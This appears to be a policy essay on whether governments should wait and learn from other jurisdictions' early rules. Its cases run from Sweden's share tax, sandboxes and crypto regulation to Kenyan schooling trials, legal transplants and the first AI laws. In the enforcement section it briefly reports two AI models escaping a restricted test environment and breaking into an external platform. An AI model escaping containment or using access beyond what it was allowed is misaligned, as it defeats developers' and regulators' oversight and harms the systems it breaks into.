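| Stockholm's share, shares open to foreign owners | 47% | 42% | 42% | 40% | 50% |

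The tax can't explain all the trading abroad. Stockholm's share of trading kept falling in 1991, after the government had halved the rate, and 44 percent of trading was still abroad in the year after repeal. Campbell and Froot suggest that brokers need time to build staff and expertise in a new place, which would explain why trading was slow both to leave and to return. Sweden had also lifted its controls on moving capital abroad, and Barr and Sellin note that the loss of trading became especially clear after that.

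A tax on bonds and other debt followed in January 1989. The top rate was only 0.015 percent for each side of a trade, yet annual turnover in the money market fell from about 1,750 billion kronor in 1988 to 532 billion in 1989. Investors mostly stayed in Sweden and avoided this tax by trading similar products that the law did not cover. The government abolished the debt tax after fifteen months and ended the share tax on 1 December 1991.

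### Did later taxes avoid the same mistake?

Britain was already taxing share trading on its own when Sweden tried it, so Sweden's experience does not show that a country can't do this alone. Britain's stamp duty, which dates back to 1694, applies when somebody becomes the registered owner of shares in a British company, so trading those shares in New York does not avoid it. Campbell and Froot compared the two systems for an American audience and concluded that a tax on the British model would work far better, although investors could still switch to untaxed products or trade less.

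The European Commission drew a similar conclusion when it proposed an EU-wide transaction tax in 2011. *Relocation, Substitution and Other Market Reactions*, a note by its officials, cites Sweden and Britain as evidence that the design of a tax influences how much trading moves. Under the proposal, an American bank selling a financial contract to a Swedish local authority would have owed tax in Sweden. To avoid the tax, a bank would have had to give up its European clients as well as European exchanges. The tax would also have covered almost every kind of financial product, making it harder to switch to untaxed products, as traders had in Sweden.

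When eleven member states decided to go ahead without the others, the Commission added a further safeguard in 2013. Shares issued in a participating country would be taxable even if both the buyer and the seller were elsewhere. *Financial Transaction Taxes in the European Union* (Hemmelgarn, Nicodème and colleagues, 2016) describes the early Swedish studies as influential and explains that the participating governments had asked for protection against relocation. This is unusually good evidence of policy learning, because the officials named the foreign failure, identified its cause and changed the design in response.

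France introduced its own tax in August 2012. It applies to purchases of shares in large companies headquartered in France, wherever the trade takes place. In *visant à élargir l'assiette de la taxe sur les transactions financières*, a report for the French National Assembly, Naegelen (2023) contrasts this with the Swedish tax and an earlier French one, both of which targeted brokers. France may therefore have learned from its own mistake as well as Sweden's, and the report doesn't establish which mattered more.

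The French financial transaction tax raised €766 million in 2013 and almost €1.9 billion in 2022, after the rate had risen from 0.2 to 0.3 percent. Trading volume fell by 10 to 20 percent in the first months. Naegelen found no sign that the tax had weakened Paris as a financial centre, but he was arguing for a broader version of it, and banks were moving business to Paris after Brexit anyway.

The same French law included a tax on high-frequency trading, in which computers place and cancel orders within fractions of a second. The tax applied only to firms operating in France and has raised no money. Naegelen gives several reasons, including generous exemptions, but the main one is that traders could move the transactions abroad. French legislators thus repeated the Swedish mistake that they had avoided in another part of the law.

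In its response to the EU proposal, *European Commission proposal for a directive on a common system of taxation*, the Swedish National Debt Office agreed that a tax without global reach would raise little money, citing Sweden's experience in the 1980s. The French revenue suggests that this was too pessimistic. A follower would have learned more from knowing how investors avoided the Swedish tax than from knowing only that it failed.

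### Did countries copy the sandbox before results were in?

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) opened the first regulatory sandbox in 2016, a scheme that lets selected companies try a new financial product on a limited number of customers, under supervision and with some rules relaxed. Hong Kong and Singapore opened theirs in the same year, according to the Competitive Enterprise Institute (2022), an American think tank that favours light regulation. Governments have since extended the idea to AI.

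The World Bank's *Four years and counting* reports that there were 73 such sandboxes for financial technology in 57 countries by November 2020. More than half dated from 2018 and 2019. Their founders had little research to read. CGAP, a research group that works on financial services for poor people, mentions one report by the FCA in *Do Regulatory Sandboxes Impact Financial Inclusion?* and says other evidence of impact "remains scarce".

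In *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding*, Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues (2024) report what they call the first evaluation of whether a sandbox helps companies raise money. Their working paper came out in November 2020, after dozens of countries had already followed Britain in setting up sandboxes. Companies entered the British sandbox at different times, so the researchers could compare those already inside with similar ones that were not. Entry increased the capital a company raised by 15 percent and its probability of raising any by 50 percent. Companies that entered were also more likely to survive and obtained more patents.

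Investors find it difficult to value a product that a regulator may later prohibit, so some of the benefit probably comes from reassuring them that the FCA is watching. *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry* (Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan, 2022) also found that the British sandbox had benefits beyond the companies taking part. The countries that copied it early seem to have chosen a scheme that worked in at least one respect, but they could not have known that from these studies.

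They were not all careless. A sandbox is cheap to set up and fairly easy to close, so trying one at once can be better than waiting, as in the worked example, if the government collects its own results. The government also has to decide what the sandbox is for. Many countries hoped sandboxes would help them reach people without bank accounts, but a 2019 report for UNSGSA, the office of a United Nations advocate for inclusive finance, found them "neither necessary nor sufficient" for this. An office that answers companies' questions about the rules could achieve similar results.

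The British studies also don't show whether customers are better off. Extra investment helps a company, but its customers may still lose money if the product is bad.

### Crypto-assets in Japan and Europe

Mt. Gox, a Tokyo bitcoin exchange that was one of the world's largest, became insolvent in February 2014. It had lost bitcoin worth nearly $500 million, according to Peter Zhang's *Japan's Crypto Regulation Evolution Post Mt. Gox Collapse* (2025). Japan amended its payment law in 2016 and from 1 April 2017 required exchanges to register. IFLR's *Virtual currencies*, a legal guide, says Japan wanted to protect customers better and had to meet international anti-money-laundering standards.

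The new law did not prevent another large theft. In January 2018 hackers stole more from the Japanese exchange Coincheck than Mt. Gox had lost. Coincheck was trading without full registration because the law allowed existing exchanges to continue while the regulator considered their applications. It had applied in September 2017, when it was already one of the country's biggest exchanges, according to Euromoney's *Japan’s FSA defends approach after Coincheck fraud*. Coincheck later compensated its customers from its own funds.

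Cryptonewz (2020) reports that Japan's regulator licensed 16 exchanges within eight months and then none for a year. The American exchange Kraken left Japan in April 2018 because of rising costs. Morrison & Foerster's *Japanese Cryptocurrency Update* (2020) reports that parliament adopted stricter rules in May 2019, which took effect a year later. A 2025 amendment added a licence for companies that only act as intermediaries, according to Chambers' *Fintech 2026*. Japan's first law was therefore incomplete, but the country corrected it as problems appeared.

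*Japan blazing trail in crypto blockchain regulations* quotes a lawyer who said that some countries were studying Japan's rules in order to write their own.

The EU adopted its Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation (MiCA) in 2023, and its requirements for exchanges began to apply on 30 December 2024, more than seven years after Japan's. Until then, customers in Europe relied on national rules, which in many member states dealt mainly with money laundering. The harm from late regulation became easier to see in November 2022, when the exchange FTX collapsed with about $8 billion of customers' money missing.

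FTX had a Japanese subsidiary, and Japanese law required it to keep customers' assets separate from its own. The subsidiary's customers could begin withdrawing in February 2023, while most other FTX customers had to wait for bankruptcy payments that started in 2025. This is a rare case in which the benefit of an early rule is visible, because the same company failed in several countries at once.

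An early law would not necessarily have protected people. FTX had its headquarters in the Bahamas, which had passed a crypto law in 2020 and registered the company under it. It is also unclear how much an earlier MiCA would have helped European customers, since many people used exchanges based outside the EU.

A European legislator who studied Japan could have learned to require exchanges to keep customers' assets separate from their own, as MiCA does. The Coincheck theft also showed the danger of letting exchanges trade while they wait for a licence. MiCA nevertheless allowed existing companies to continue under national law for up to 18 months, although member states could shorten the period. Even a legislator who knew the danger might have accepted some transition, because closing every unlicensed exchange on the first day would have left customers unable to trade.

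### Britain waits for the United States

Bank capital rules determine how much of a bank's funding must come from its shareholders, so that it can absorb losses without failing. After the 2008 financial crisis, countries drew up an agreement on these rules, and Basel 3.1 is its latest part. Among other changes, Basel 3.1 limits how far a bank can reduce its requirement by using its own estimates of risk.

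Britain's bank supervisor, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), has twice postponed the start. In September 2024, after hearing from banks, it moved the date back six months to 1 January 2026. On 17 January 2025 it added another year. MNI's *BOE* (2025) quotes the PRA as saying this delay would allow "greater clarity to emerge" about American plans.

The final rules are in the Prudential Regulation Authority's *PS1/26* (2026), published on 20 January 2026. Most of them take effect on 1 January 2027, but the rules for banks that use their own models to measure the risk of trading losses take effect on 1 January 2028. The PRA shortened the phase-in period to keep 2030 as the date for full implementation.

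The PRA attributes the 2025 delay to uncertainty about when other major jurisdictions would adopt the standards, and to concerns about competitiveness and growth. Neither reason involves finding out whether the rules make banks safer. Apart from the rules on trading risk, the PRA made no substantive changes to the versions it had published before the final statement, and it judged that the cost-benefit analysis from its 2022 consultation was still appropriate. It changed the trading rules partly because banks trade across borders and it saw a benefit in keeping its rules roughly aligned with those of other countries.

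A government that says it is watching developments abroad may be *waiting for evidence* of what a rule does, or *waiting for competitors* to show whether they will accept the same rule. Two years of data from a small country with strict bank rules would help a government waiting for evidence but would hardly matter to one waiting for competitors. A firm American commitment to a date would help the government waiting for competitors, though it would reveal nothing about whether the rule works.

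Waiting for competitors can still be sensible. Suppose a rule would bring a country 10 units of welfare a year if its rivals adopted it too, but only 4 if they didn't, because some business would leave. The rule is worth having either way, so waiting two years for the rivals to decide would forfeit 8 units without changing the country's decision. But suppose the country would instead lose 5 units a year by acting alone. Then the rule is worth having only if the rivals adopt it, and the country should wait. A regulator that postpones a rule for this reason therefore needs to estimate how much business the country would lose by acting alone.

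The decision a regulator is waiting for may also never come. French legislators voted to extend their share tax, starting in January 2018, to shares bought and sold within the same day. They repealed the extension before it took effect, partly because of practical difficulties and partly because the EU was negotiating a tax that would cover those trades. The EU tax needed the agreement of every participating government. *Financial transaction tax (FTT)*, a European Parliament briefing by Baert, reports that the Commission now intends to withdraw the proposal. By 2023, 80 to 90 percent of trades were still escaping the French tax.

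In AI policy, the British business secretary's worry that mandatory testing could leave Britain without access to foreign models is mostly a reason for this second kind of waiting. Evidence that such testing reduces accidents elsewhere would not ease that worry, but it might ease if several large markets adopted similar tests.

### Why the costs show first

When firms can move, some drawbacks of an early rule show up quickly. Much of Stockholm's trading had gone abroad within a few years, and Kraken left Japan about a year after the registration law took effect. The benefits are harder to observe, as they were with the GDPR. If stricter capital rules keep a bank from failing in 2031, nobody will be able to point to the failure they prevented. Japan's rule on customers' assets had been in force for more than five years before the collapse of FTX showed its value so clearly.

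The sandbox differs in that its first measured effect was a benefit, but this too was an effect on companies. Economists could measure it using investment data that had already been collected for other purposes. Finding out whether customers received better products would have required new data.

Even the first country's visible losses may be a poor guide to what a later adopter would lose. Trading could leave Stockholm because London did not charge the Swedish tax, but the Commission's officials point out that relocation becomes less likely as more countries adopt a tax. Similarly, an AI company that withholds a model from one strict country might not withhold it from five large markets with the same rule, so the number of products missing from the first country could overstate what later adopters would lose.

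## Do lessons from one jurisdiction hold in another?

A regulator can draw the wrong conclusion for its own country from a foreign study, even if the study is correct. *External validity* is the degree to which a result found in one place holds in another. An experiment in Kenya suggests that a result can fail to hold even within the same country when a different organisation runs the same programme.

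### One programme, two managers

Kenya's public primary schools had a severe shortage of teachers. One remedy is to hire qualified teachers on short contracts, at a quarter to a half of the average civil-service salary, and let schools replace those who do badly. Trials in western Kenya and the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh had found that pupils learned more when schools did this. In 2009 the Kenyan government announced that it would fund contract teachers itself.

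*Experimental evidence on scaling up education reforms in Kenya* (Bold, Kimenyi and colleagues, 2018) describes the trial that accompanied this plan. The researchers randomly divided 192 public schools from all eight provinces into three groups of 64. The charity World Vision ran the contract-teacher programme in one group and the government ran it in another, with the same contract terms. The third group got no teacher from the trial. The programme began in June 2010, and the researchers tested pupils in English and maths in October 2011.

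Pupils in the World Vision schools scored 0.18 standard deviations higher than pupils in schools without the programme, enough to lift a pupil from the middle of the ranking to above about 57 percent of the others. In the government's schools the gain was 0.02 standard deviations, which is indistinguishable from zero.

These figures adjust for each school's scores before the trial. Without that adjustment, the gains are 0.15 and 0.12, too close to tell apart. The schools in the government's group happened to start with better scores, so comparing only the final scores makes its programme look more effective than it was. Bold and colleagues checked the random assignment and found nothing wrong with it, which makes the adjustment reasonable. But the difference between the two managers is less certain than it appears from the adjusted figures alone.

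Differences between the teachers explained little of the gap, but politics may explain more. In October 2010, four months into the trial, the education ministry came under political pressure and hired 18,000 contract teachers across the country. The national teachers' union demanded permanent jobs and union wages for them, and in September 2011 the government made their posts permanent. Bold and colleagues suggest that teachers in the government's part of the trial stopped believing that their jobs depended on their performance. The government also paid its teachers later than World Vision did, and pupils improved less where pay was late.

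A small pilot can't reveal opposition that only a large programme will provoke. A union that isn't threatened by a charity filling 64 posts has good reason to fight a ministry filling 18,000. Similarly, if ten AI companies volunteer for a trial of safety audits, their good behaviour is weak evidence of how the industry would respond to a law that made audits compulsory.

The ministry also acted before it could learn much from its own trial. The largest gain, 0.4 standard deviations, came in schools that paid contract teachers more and trained parents' committees to supervise them, but the government did not use this combination in the national programme. The figure is rough because only 16 schools were due to try the combination.

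### How much do results vary?

Kenya could be an unusual case. Vivalt (2020) examined a large collection of studies of development programmes and found that the same type of programme had very different effects in different studies. The collection contained 15,024 estimates from 635 papers on 20 types of programme, according to 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that interviewed her.

The online discussion *How Much Can We Generalize from Impact Evaluations?* quotes a version of her paper on how often positive results repeat. After one study finds a statistically significant positive effect, meaning one that chance alone would rarely produce, the next study of the same type of programme has a 32 percent chance of finding one too, a 61 percent chance of finding no significant effect and a 7 percent chance of finding a significant negative effect.

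These odds probably exaggerate how much the programmes themselves vary. A small study can easily miss a real effect, so "nothing significant" doesn't mean that the programme failed. But Vivalt also found that programmes run by governments had smaller effects than those run by academics or charities, even after she allowed for study size, which fits the Kenyan result. Some of the variation is therefore predictable, and she could reduce it appreciably by accounting for such features.

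### Can a country borrow a law?

A *legal transplant* is a rule that one country adopts from another. In 1974 two scholars published influential and rather different accounts of how transplants work.

In *Legal Transplants*, Watson (1974) challenged the idea that a country's law is closely connected to its society. The history of Roman law supports him. Mousourakis (2013), in *Legal Transplants and Legal Development*, points out that Roman law governed Catholic, Calvinist and Lutheran countries, some living mainly from farming and others from trade, even though many of its rules were badly out of date.

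Kahn-Freund (1974) was more cautious in *On Uses and Misuses of Comparative Law*. He placed laws on a scale from those that transfer like a carburettor between cars, which only has to be installed properly, to those that may be rejected, like a transplanted kidney. Rules on a shipowner's liability are close to the carburettor end. For most other laws, he thought, a legislator has to estimate the risk of rejection.

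In the eighteenth century, Montesquieu attributed the risk that a law would fail in another country largely to differences in climate, religion and ways of life. Kahn-Freund believed that these obstacles had shrunk among industrial countries, where even divorce law had moved from Australia and New Zealand to England. He thought the main obstacle had become political, because a rule might depend on how a country divides power between ministers, courts and agencies, or on which organised groups could block it.

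Kahn-Freund's main example was Britain's Industrial Relations Act of 1971, which borrowed heavily from American law. An American collective agreement was usually a formal document for one workplace, written in terms that a court could interpret. A British one was often a resolution by a standing committee, in negotiations that never really ended. Kahn-Freund expected the borrowed rules to fail, and Parliament repealed the Act in 1974. But British unions had fought it hard, and might have defeated a home-grown law too.

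Watson and Kahn-Freund can both be largely right, because Watson was mainly explaining how rules spread, while Kahn-Freund wanted to know whether they would work once adopted. Graziadei (2006), in *Comparative Law as the Study of Transplants and Receptions*, gives an example in which a legal text was easy to copy but its effect depended on the judges. Italy and the Netherlands more or less translated the French civil code. French courts used one of its articles to build a broad system of liability without fault for damage caused by objects in a person's care, but Italian and Dutch courts did not expand the same provision in that way.

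Berkowitz, Pistor and Richard (2001), in *Economic Development, Legality, and the Transplant Effect*, tested whether it matters how a country borrows law. Of the 49 countries they studied, ten had developed their legal systems largely by themselves and 39 had received theirs from abroad, mostly in the nineteenth century. They called a receiving country receptive if it had adapted the foreign law or if its people already knew the law's basic principles. They classed Japan as receptive because its drafters compared French and German models and left room for local custom, and Colombia as unreceptive because it had copied a Spanish commercial code almost blindly.

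They then compared how well legal institutions worked between 1980 and 1995, using ratings of the courts, corruption and the safety of property and contracts. How a country had received its law mattered more than where the law came from. Receptive countries did about as well as those that had developed their own law. Unreceptive ones scored 0.7 standard deviations lower, after adjusting for legal family and OECD membership.

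This evidence is suggestive rather than conclusive. Australia and Canada count as receptive because settlers brought English law with them, but they differ from Peru or Indonesia in many other ways that could affect their courts. The study also covers whole legal systems, so it can't show that a single AI law would fail if a country copied it unchanged. Berkowitz and colleagues cautiously advise governments to borrow from countries with a similar legal heritage, or to invest in legal information and training before they adopt a foreign law. A country that used a waiting period to prepare in this way could benefit even if little evidence emerged from abroad.

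### Which lessons from an AI rule travel?

The evidence from Kenya and from legal history suggests a rough rule that a lesson is more likely to hold in another jurisdiction if it depends mainly on the technology than if it depends on the officials, courts and organised groups of the country where it arose.

Facts about AI models are the lessons most likely to hold in another jurisdiction. If a testing institute in Seoul finds that a model will help users break into computer networks, the same model will do so in Toronto. Evaluation methods also transfer easily, much like the carburettor in Kahn-Freund's analogy, because another institute can run the same test on the same software to check the result. The main exceptions come from differences in use. A safeguard that works in English may fail in another language, and a medical system may do worse on patients unlike those in its training data.

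Lessons about drafting errors hold fairly well across jurisdictions. A definition that covers only one kind of software will become outdated wherever companies switch to another kind, and they are all switching to much the same technology. But courts can repair a bad text or make it worse. Britain's Race Relations Act of 1968 adopted American wording on "national origins", and Kahn-Freund notes that the phrase could mean something quite different in a country without America's long history of immigration. A regulator that waits should therefore check whether a foreign court has already dealt with the problem, and whether its own judges would read the words the same way.

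Compliance costs in one jurisdiction are only partly a guide to those in another. Testing a product may cost the same everywhere, but firms spread that cost over markets of very different sizes. If a rule requires €1 million of tests, a company with ten million customers in a large market pays 10 cents per customer, while a company with 200,000 customers in a small market pays €5 per customer and may leave. But a firm that has already done the tests for the EU may pay almost nothing to satisfy an identical rule elsewhere. If a jurisdiction changes the rule to suit local conditions, firms lose some of that saving.

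Enforcement results in one jurisdiction are a poor guide to results in another because they depend on the enforcer. The GDPR's uneven effects within the EU are one example. A fine that changes a company's behaviour in one country may have no effect in another where appeals take ten years or the agency has three inspectors.

Public acceptance also depends heavily on local conditions. People who trust their government may welcome a public register of AI systems, which others would see as surveillance. A union or industry association may be able to block a rule that its counterpart abroad has accepted. A minister can't learn from a foreign vote or opinion poll how such groups will behave at home.

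A law reduces harm only if it identifies a real danger, describes it properly, remains affordable and has somebody to enforce it. If a foreign law fails, a regulator learning from it needs to find out which of these conditions it didn't meet.

### When the waiting country is no longer a fair comparison

In the Kenyan trial, the schools that were not given a contract teacher were the *control group*, which shows what would have happened without the programme. Researchers would like to use countries without an AI law in the same way, but the Brussels effect can distort the comparison, as it did with the GDPR.

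Comparing a country that has an AI law with one that doesn't can understate the law's effect, because companies may sell the products they changed to comply in both countries. Suppose AI hiring tools wrongly reject 10 in every 1,000 applicants in each of two countries. One country passes a law that lowers the number to 6. In the other, half the market uses tools from companies that sell the improved version everywhere, so the number falls to 8 without a law. A researcher who then compares the two countries finds a difference of 2, although the law prevented 4 wrongful rejections per 1,000 applicants at home and 2 abroad. If every company sold the improved version everywhere, the difference would be zero, and the law would appear to have had no effect.

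Movement between countries can distort the measurement of costs in the opposite direction. If an AI company shifts 100 jobs from the regulated country to the waiting one, the gap in employment between them grows by 200. A simple comparison can therefore understate a law's benefits while overstating the jobs it cost. (Compliance costs may also spread abroad with the improved product, which would make them look too small.)

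The trial in Kenya had a mild version of this problem. The national programme also placed teachers in the control schools, about one for every two schools. It placed similar numbers in the trial's other groups, so the comparison still shows the effect of one additional contract teacher, though not how schools would have done with none.

The contaminated comparison is sometimes more useful to a follower. In the hiring example, wrongful rejections in the waiting country have already fallen from 10 to 8. If that country copied the law, it could expect to prevent another 2, not 4, as long as the early adopter kept its rule. Researchers who want to know whether the law itself works would do better to study firms that sell in only one country, or to compare each country with its own past.

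### How much has to carry over?

The worked example assumed that two years of foreign experience would settle for certain whether the rule was good at home. Let *t* be the probability that it does. Otherwise, parliament learns nothing useful and adopts the rule anyway. The average gain in each of the eight remaining years is 6 units if the foreign result settles the question and 2.8 if it doesn't, so waiting is worth

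8 × (6*t* + 2.8 × (1 − *t*)) = 8 × (2.8 + 3.2*t*).

This beats the 28 units from a permanent rule on the first day if *t* is above about 0.22, the same threshold as for a parliament that may ignore the evidence. That threshold is fairly low, but both risks may apply at once. If there is an even chance that the result carries over and, independently, an even chance that parliament will act on it, the combined probability is 0.25 and waiting is only slightly better than the permanent rule.

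The requirement rises quickly if the evidence takes longer to arrive.

| Years until the foreign result arrives | Lowest *t* at which waiting beats a permanent rule now |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.22 |
| 3 | 0.38 |
| 4 | 0.58 |
| 5 | 0.88 |

The minimum *t* also rises if parliament can't tell a relevant result from an irrelevant one. Suppose parliament always follows the foreign verdict, but a verdict that fails to carry over has no connection with conditions at home. Parliament will then reject some good rules and adopt some bad ones with misplaced confidence. Even after a wait of only two years, *t* has to exceed about 0.42. Parliament therefore benefits considerably from knowing when to disregard a foreign result.

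A parliament that can repeal a bad rule after two years should still act now, whatever the value of *t*. Regulators also don't need to ask whether evidence from their own country's trial applies there, although a small trial may still mislead them about the effects of a national law, as Kenya's could have done.

### Questions to ask about a foreign result

A regulator can catch many of these problems by asking a few questions before it relies on a result from abroad:

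- Who carried out the rule, and does the home agency have similar staff, powers and money? If not, the regulator should expect a different effect, and probably a smaller one if its agency is weaker.
- What did the researchers compare the regulated firms with? If the comparison firms had also changed their products to meet the rule, the measured effect is likely to be too small.
- Did the result come from a pilot or from a law that applied to everyone? Volunteers may be unusually willing to comply, and opponents may not have bothered to organise yet.
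- Does the rule depend on a balance of power that the home country lacks? Kahn-Freund would have legislators ask this about any foreign model, and then ask which organised groups at home would accept it.
- How many firms at home already follow the foreign rule? The answer affects both what a domestic law would cost and how much it would add.
- What could officials check at home within a few months? They might run the foreign safety test in the local language, ask a judge to interpret the foreign definition, or have ten small companies estimate what it would cost them to comply.

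## What have the first AI laws taught so far?

Governments that have held back from AI legislation now have several early laws to study. The table lists the best known.

| Law | Main duties | Starting dates |
|---|---|---|
| New York City, Local Law 144 | Yearly bias audits of automated hiring tools, with a published summary | Enforcement from July 2023 |
| China, interim measures on generative AI | Lawful training data; registration of services that could influence public opinion | August 2023 |
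| China, labelling measures | Visible and hidden labels on AI-generated content | September 2025 |
| EU, AI Act | Bans on some uses; duties for general-purpose models; stricter duties for high-risk systems | Bans from February 2025, general-purpose models from August 2025, high-risk systems from December 2027 |
| California, SB 53 | Published safety plans and incident reports from the largest developers | January 2026 |
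| South Korea, AI Basic Act | Risk reviews for "high-impact" systems; notice to users | January 2026 |
| Colorado, SB 24-205 | Reasonable care to prevent discrimination by AI in decisions such as hiring and lending | Due in February 2026; postponed, then narrowed |

### Europe revises its law before most of it applies

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, when most AI products did a single job, such as ranking job applicants or recognising faces. The draft banned a few uses and set demanding requirements for *high-risk* ones, including many in hiring, education and policing. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, while legislators were still negotiating. The draft did not suit it, because one model can write a poem or assess a job application, and its developer can't know in advance which it will do. Legislators therefore added duties for developers of general-purpose models,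 and further duties for developers of the most powerful ones.

The Act originally gave developers of most high-risk systems until 2 August 2026 to comply. Six days before that deadline, the AI part of the Digital Omnibus came into force as the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). It extended the deadline to 2 December 2027 for systems that the Act lists by use, such as hiring software, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

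According to the preamble, technical standards were late, and so were many of the national authorities that should enforce the duties. Standards matter because they turn a general requirement, such as accuracy, into tests a company can run. Citing a European Parliament briefing, Gao (2026) reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, written for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, that by March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission which office would be their contact point for enforcement.

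Few politicians defended the old date. The European Parliament adopted its version of the delay by 569 votes to 45, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Artificial Intelligence Act*. The Commission had wanted the new date to depend on when the standards were ready, but Parliament preferred fixed dates so that companies could plan.

A country drafting its own law can already learn from the postponement that it should write the standards and staff the authorities before setting a date for the high-risk duties. The preamble attributes the "heavier than expected" compliance burden to missing standards and authorities. The postponement is not proof that the duties are too strict, because no company had yet had to meet them.

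The regulation also corrects several faults in the original text, which other drafters can now avoid:

- AI that serves as a *safety component* of a product can count as high-risk, but the old definition left companies unsure whether this included AI that merely makes a machine more convenient or efficient. The new one covers components that are meant to prevent danger or whose failure would cause it.
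- Every company that developed or used AI had to ensure that its staff knew enough about it. This was a particular burden for small companies. They must now take measures to support their staff's learning but need not guarantee any particular level of knowledge.
- Makers of machinery faced overlapping requirements under the AI Act and the EU's machinery law. The Commission will now write the AI requirements into the machinery law.
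- The original bans did not explicitly cover apps that create fake nude images of real people, or AI that generates child sexual abuse material. New bans on both apply from 2 December 2026.

Lawmakers added the new bans after seeing how people used the technology, and a government with no AI law could have learned the same thing at the same time. The other three corrections depended on somebody having to prepare for the law.

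### The first months of enforcement

Developers of general-purpose models have had duties under the AI Act since August 2025, but the Commission's AI Office could not enforce them for the first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, test models, order changes and impose fines. It sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model developers. He describes the Office's earlier approach as very cooperative. The Office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers.

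Critics doubt that the EU has enough staff to enforce its AI Act. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counted 36 staff in the unit that evaluates models. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, summarises a *New York Times* report from late September that put the AI safety unit's staff at about 40. He also reports that Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament from the same party family as the Commission's president, called enforcement "not on the level" he would like. According to Digital Journal's *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* (2026), the EU responds that the Act is powerful enough because it forces companies to assess and reduce risks under threat of heavy fines or bans.

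Forty people may be too few, but it is hard to tell from the number alone, because only a few companies develop the most powerful models. An incident in July 2026 is more informative. Two OpenAI models escaped from a restricted test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Brando Benifei, who had helped steer the AI Act through Parliament, complained that the EU learned of this from a company's blog post. The *New York Times* reported that it was unclear whether the AI Office could act, because the Act generally exempts testing before a model's release. Hiring more inspectors would not resolve that uncertainty. The lesson for other countries is that a law on frontier models should state clearly whether it covers models a company is still testing.

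### New York City and Colorado

New York City's law on hiring tools has been in force long enough for outsiders to check whether employers obey it. An employer that uses such a tool must hire an independent auditor to compare how often the tool selects people of different sexes and races. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and tell applicants about the tool.

Lucas Wright of Cornell University and colleagues had student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for these documents. In a 2024 paper, they reported finding 18 audits and 13 notices to applicants.

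The small number of audits could reflect mass evasion or the law's limited scope. The law covers a tool only if it replaces or substantially assists human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. If 20 of the 391 employers used a covered tool, 18 audits would mean that 90 percent complied. If half of the 391 did, only about 9 percent would have complied. Wright and colleagues call this problem *null compliance*, because an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer broke the law or had no duty to publish one.

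New York State's comptroller, who audits public bodies, reported on the city's enforcement in December 2025. City officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one possible violation. The comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17. The city mostly waited for complaints and received two in two years. Few complaints should be expected, since applicants seldom know that software rejected them.

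Regulators elsewhere can draw unusually clear lessons about drafting and enforcement from the two studies. A city writing a similar law could require every large employer to state whether it uses a hiring tool, and send inspectors instead of waiting for complaints. But the studies don't show whether bias audits make hiring fairer, because so few audits have been published that researchers have little to compare.

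Colorado passed a much broader law in May 2024. It would have required companies that develop or use AI for important decisions, such as those about jobs, loans and housing, to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Governor Jared Polis signed it with reservations and urged legislators to improve it before it took effect. In August 2025 they delayed its start from February to June 2026, and they have since narrowed it. Regulators elsewhere can learn from Colorado what companies object to and how much pressure a single state comes under, but not whether a duty of reasonable care reduces discrimination, because legislators began to revise the law before anybody had to comply.

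### China, South Korea and California

China's regulators changed their rules on generative AI before the rules took effect, as the EU later did. The April 2023 draft would have made companies responsible for the accuracy of their training data. The final version, published three months later, instead required them to take effective measures to improve it, and exempted systems not offered to the public. By the end of 2024, companies had registered 302 generative AI services with the national regulator.

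That number shows that registration did not stop companies from launching products, but it provides little evidence about harm. The review also covers whether a chatbot's answers are politically acceptable to the government, so a democracy would have to work out how much of the burden comes from a requirement it would never impose.

China's labelling rules are easier for others to learn from. Companies must put a visible mark on AI-generated content and hide another in the file. The EU has required machine-readable marks since August 2026, although systems already on the market had until 2 December. Gao reports that more than 180 organisations signed the EU's code of practice on such labelling. Chinese findings on whether a hidden mark survives cropping or copying should hold abroad, but findings on how much people trust labelled pictures may not.

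South Korea chose much lighter duties than the EU. Developers of "high-impact" systems file a risk review with the science ministry and need no outside audit, according to Anda Bologa's essay for CEPA, a Washington think tank. Fines are capped at 30 million won, about €21,000. The AI Act allows fines of up to 7 percent of a company's worldwide turnover, or €70 million for a company with a turnover of €1 billion. The Korean government also promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. Other regulators should therefore be able to learn from that year whether companies understand the definitions and how much paperwork they face, but not whether the penalties deter anyone.

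California's SB 53 covers fewer companies. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill in 2024, asked a group of experts for advice, and signed SB 53 in September 2025. The largest developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, protect whistleblowers, and normally report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. They must also summarize for the state the catastrophic risks they see in using their own models internally, which gives officials some information about models that are not on the market.

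SB 53 should be particularly useful to other governments because it requires the state to publish what it learns. From 2027, California's emergency services office must publish a yearly report on the incidents, without naming companies. These reports could show roughly how many incidents developers report and of what kind, which no government knew when it wrote its first AI law. But low numbers would be ambiguous, as they were in New York City, because they could mean either that the models are safe or that companies aren't reporting incidents.

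In December 2025, New York State's governor signed a law on frontier models without waiting for that report. The governor had first agreed on changes that brought the law much closer to SB 53. Companies benefit when two states have similar rules, so moving closer to SB 53 may have been sensible, but it was not policy learning because SB 53 had not yet taken effect.

### What the waiting governments did with this

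According to IAPP's *Global AI Governance Law and Policy*, officials had said since 2018 that general rules for AI would be inappropriate in Britain "at this stage". The European Commission did not propose the AI Act until 2021, so the original British position was not based on European experience.

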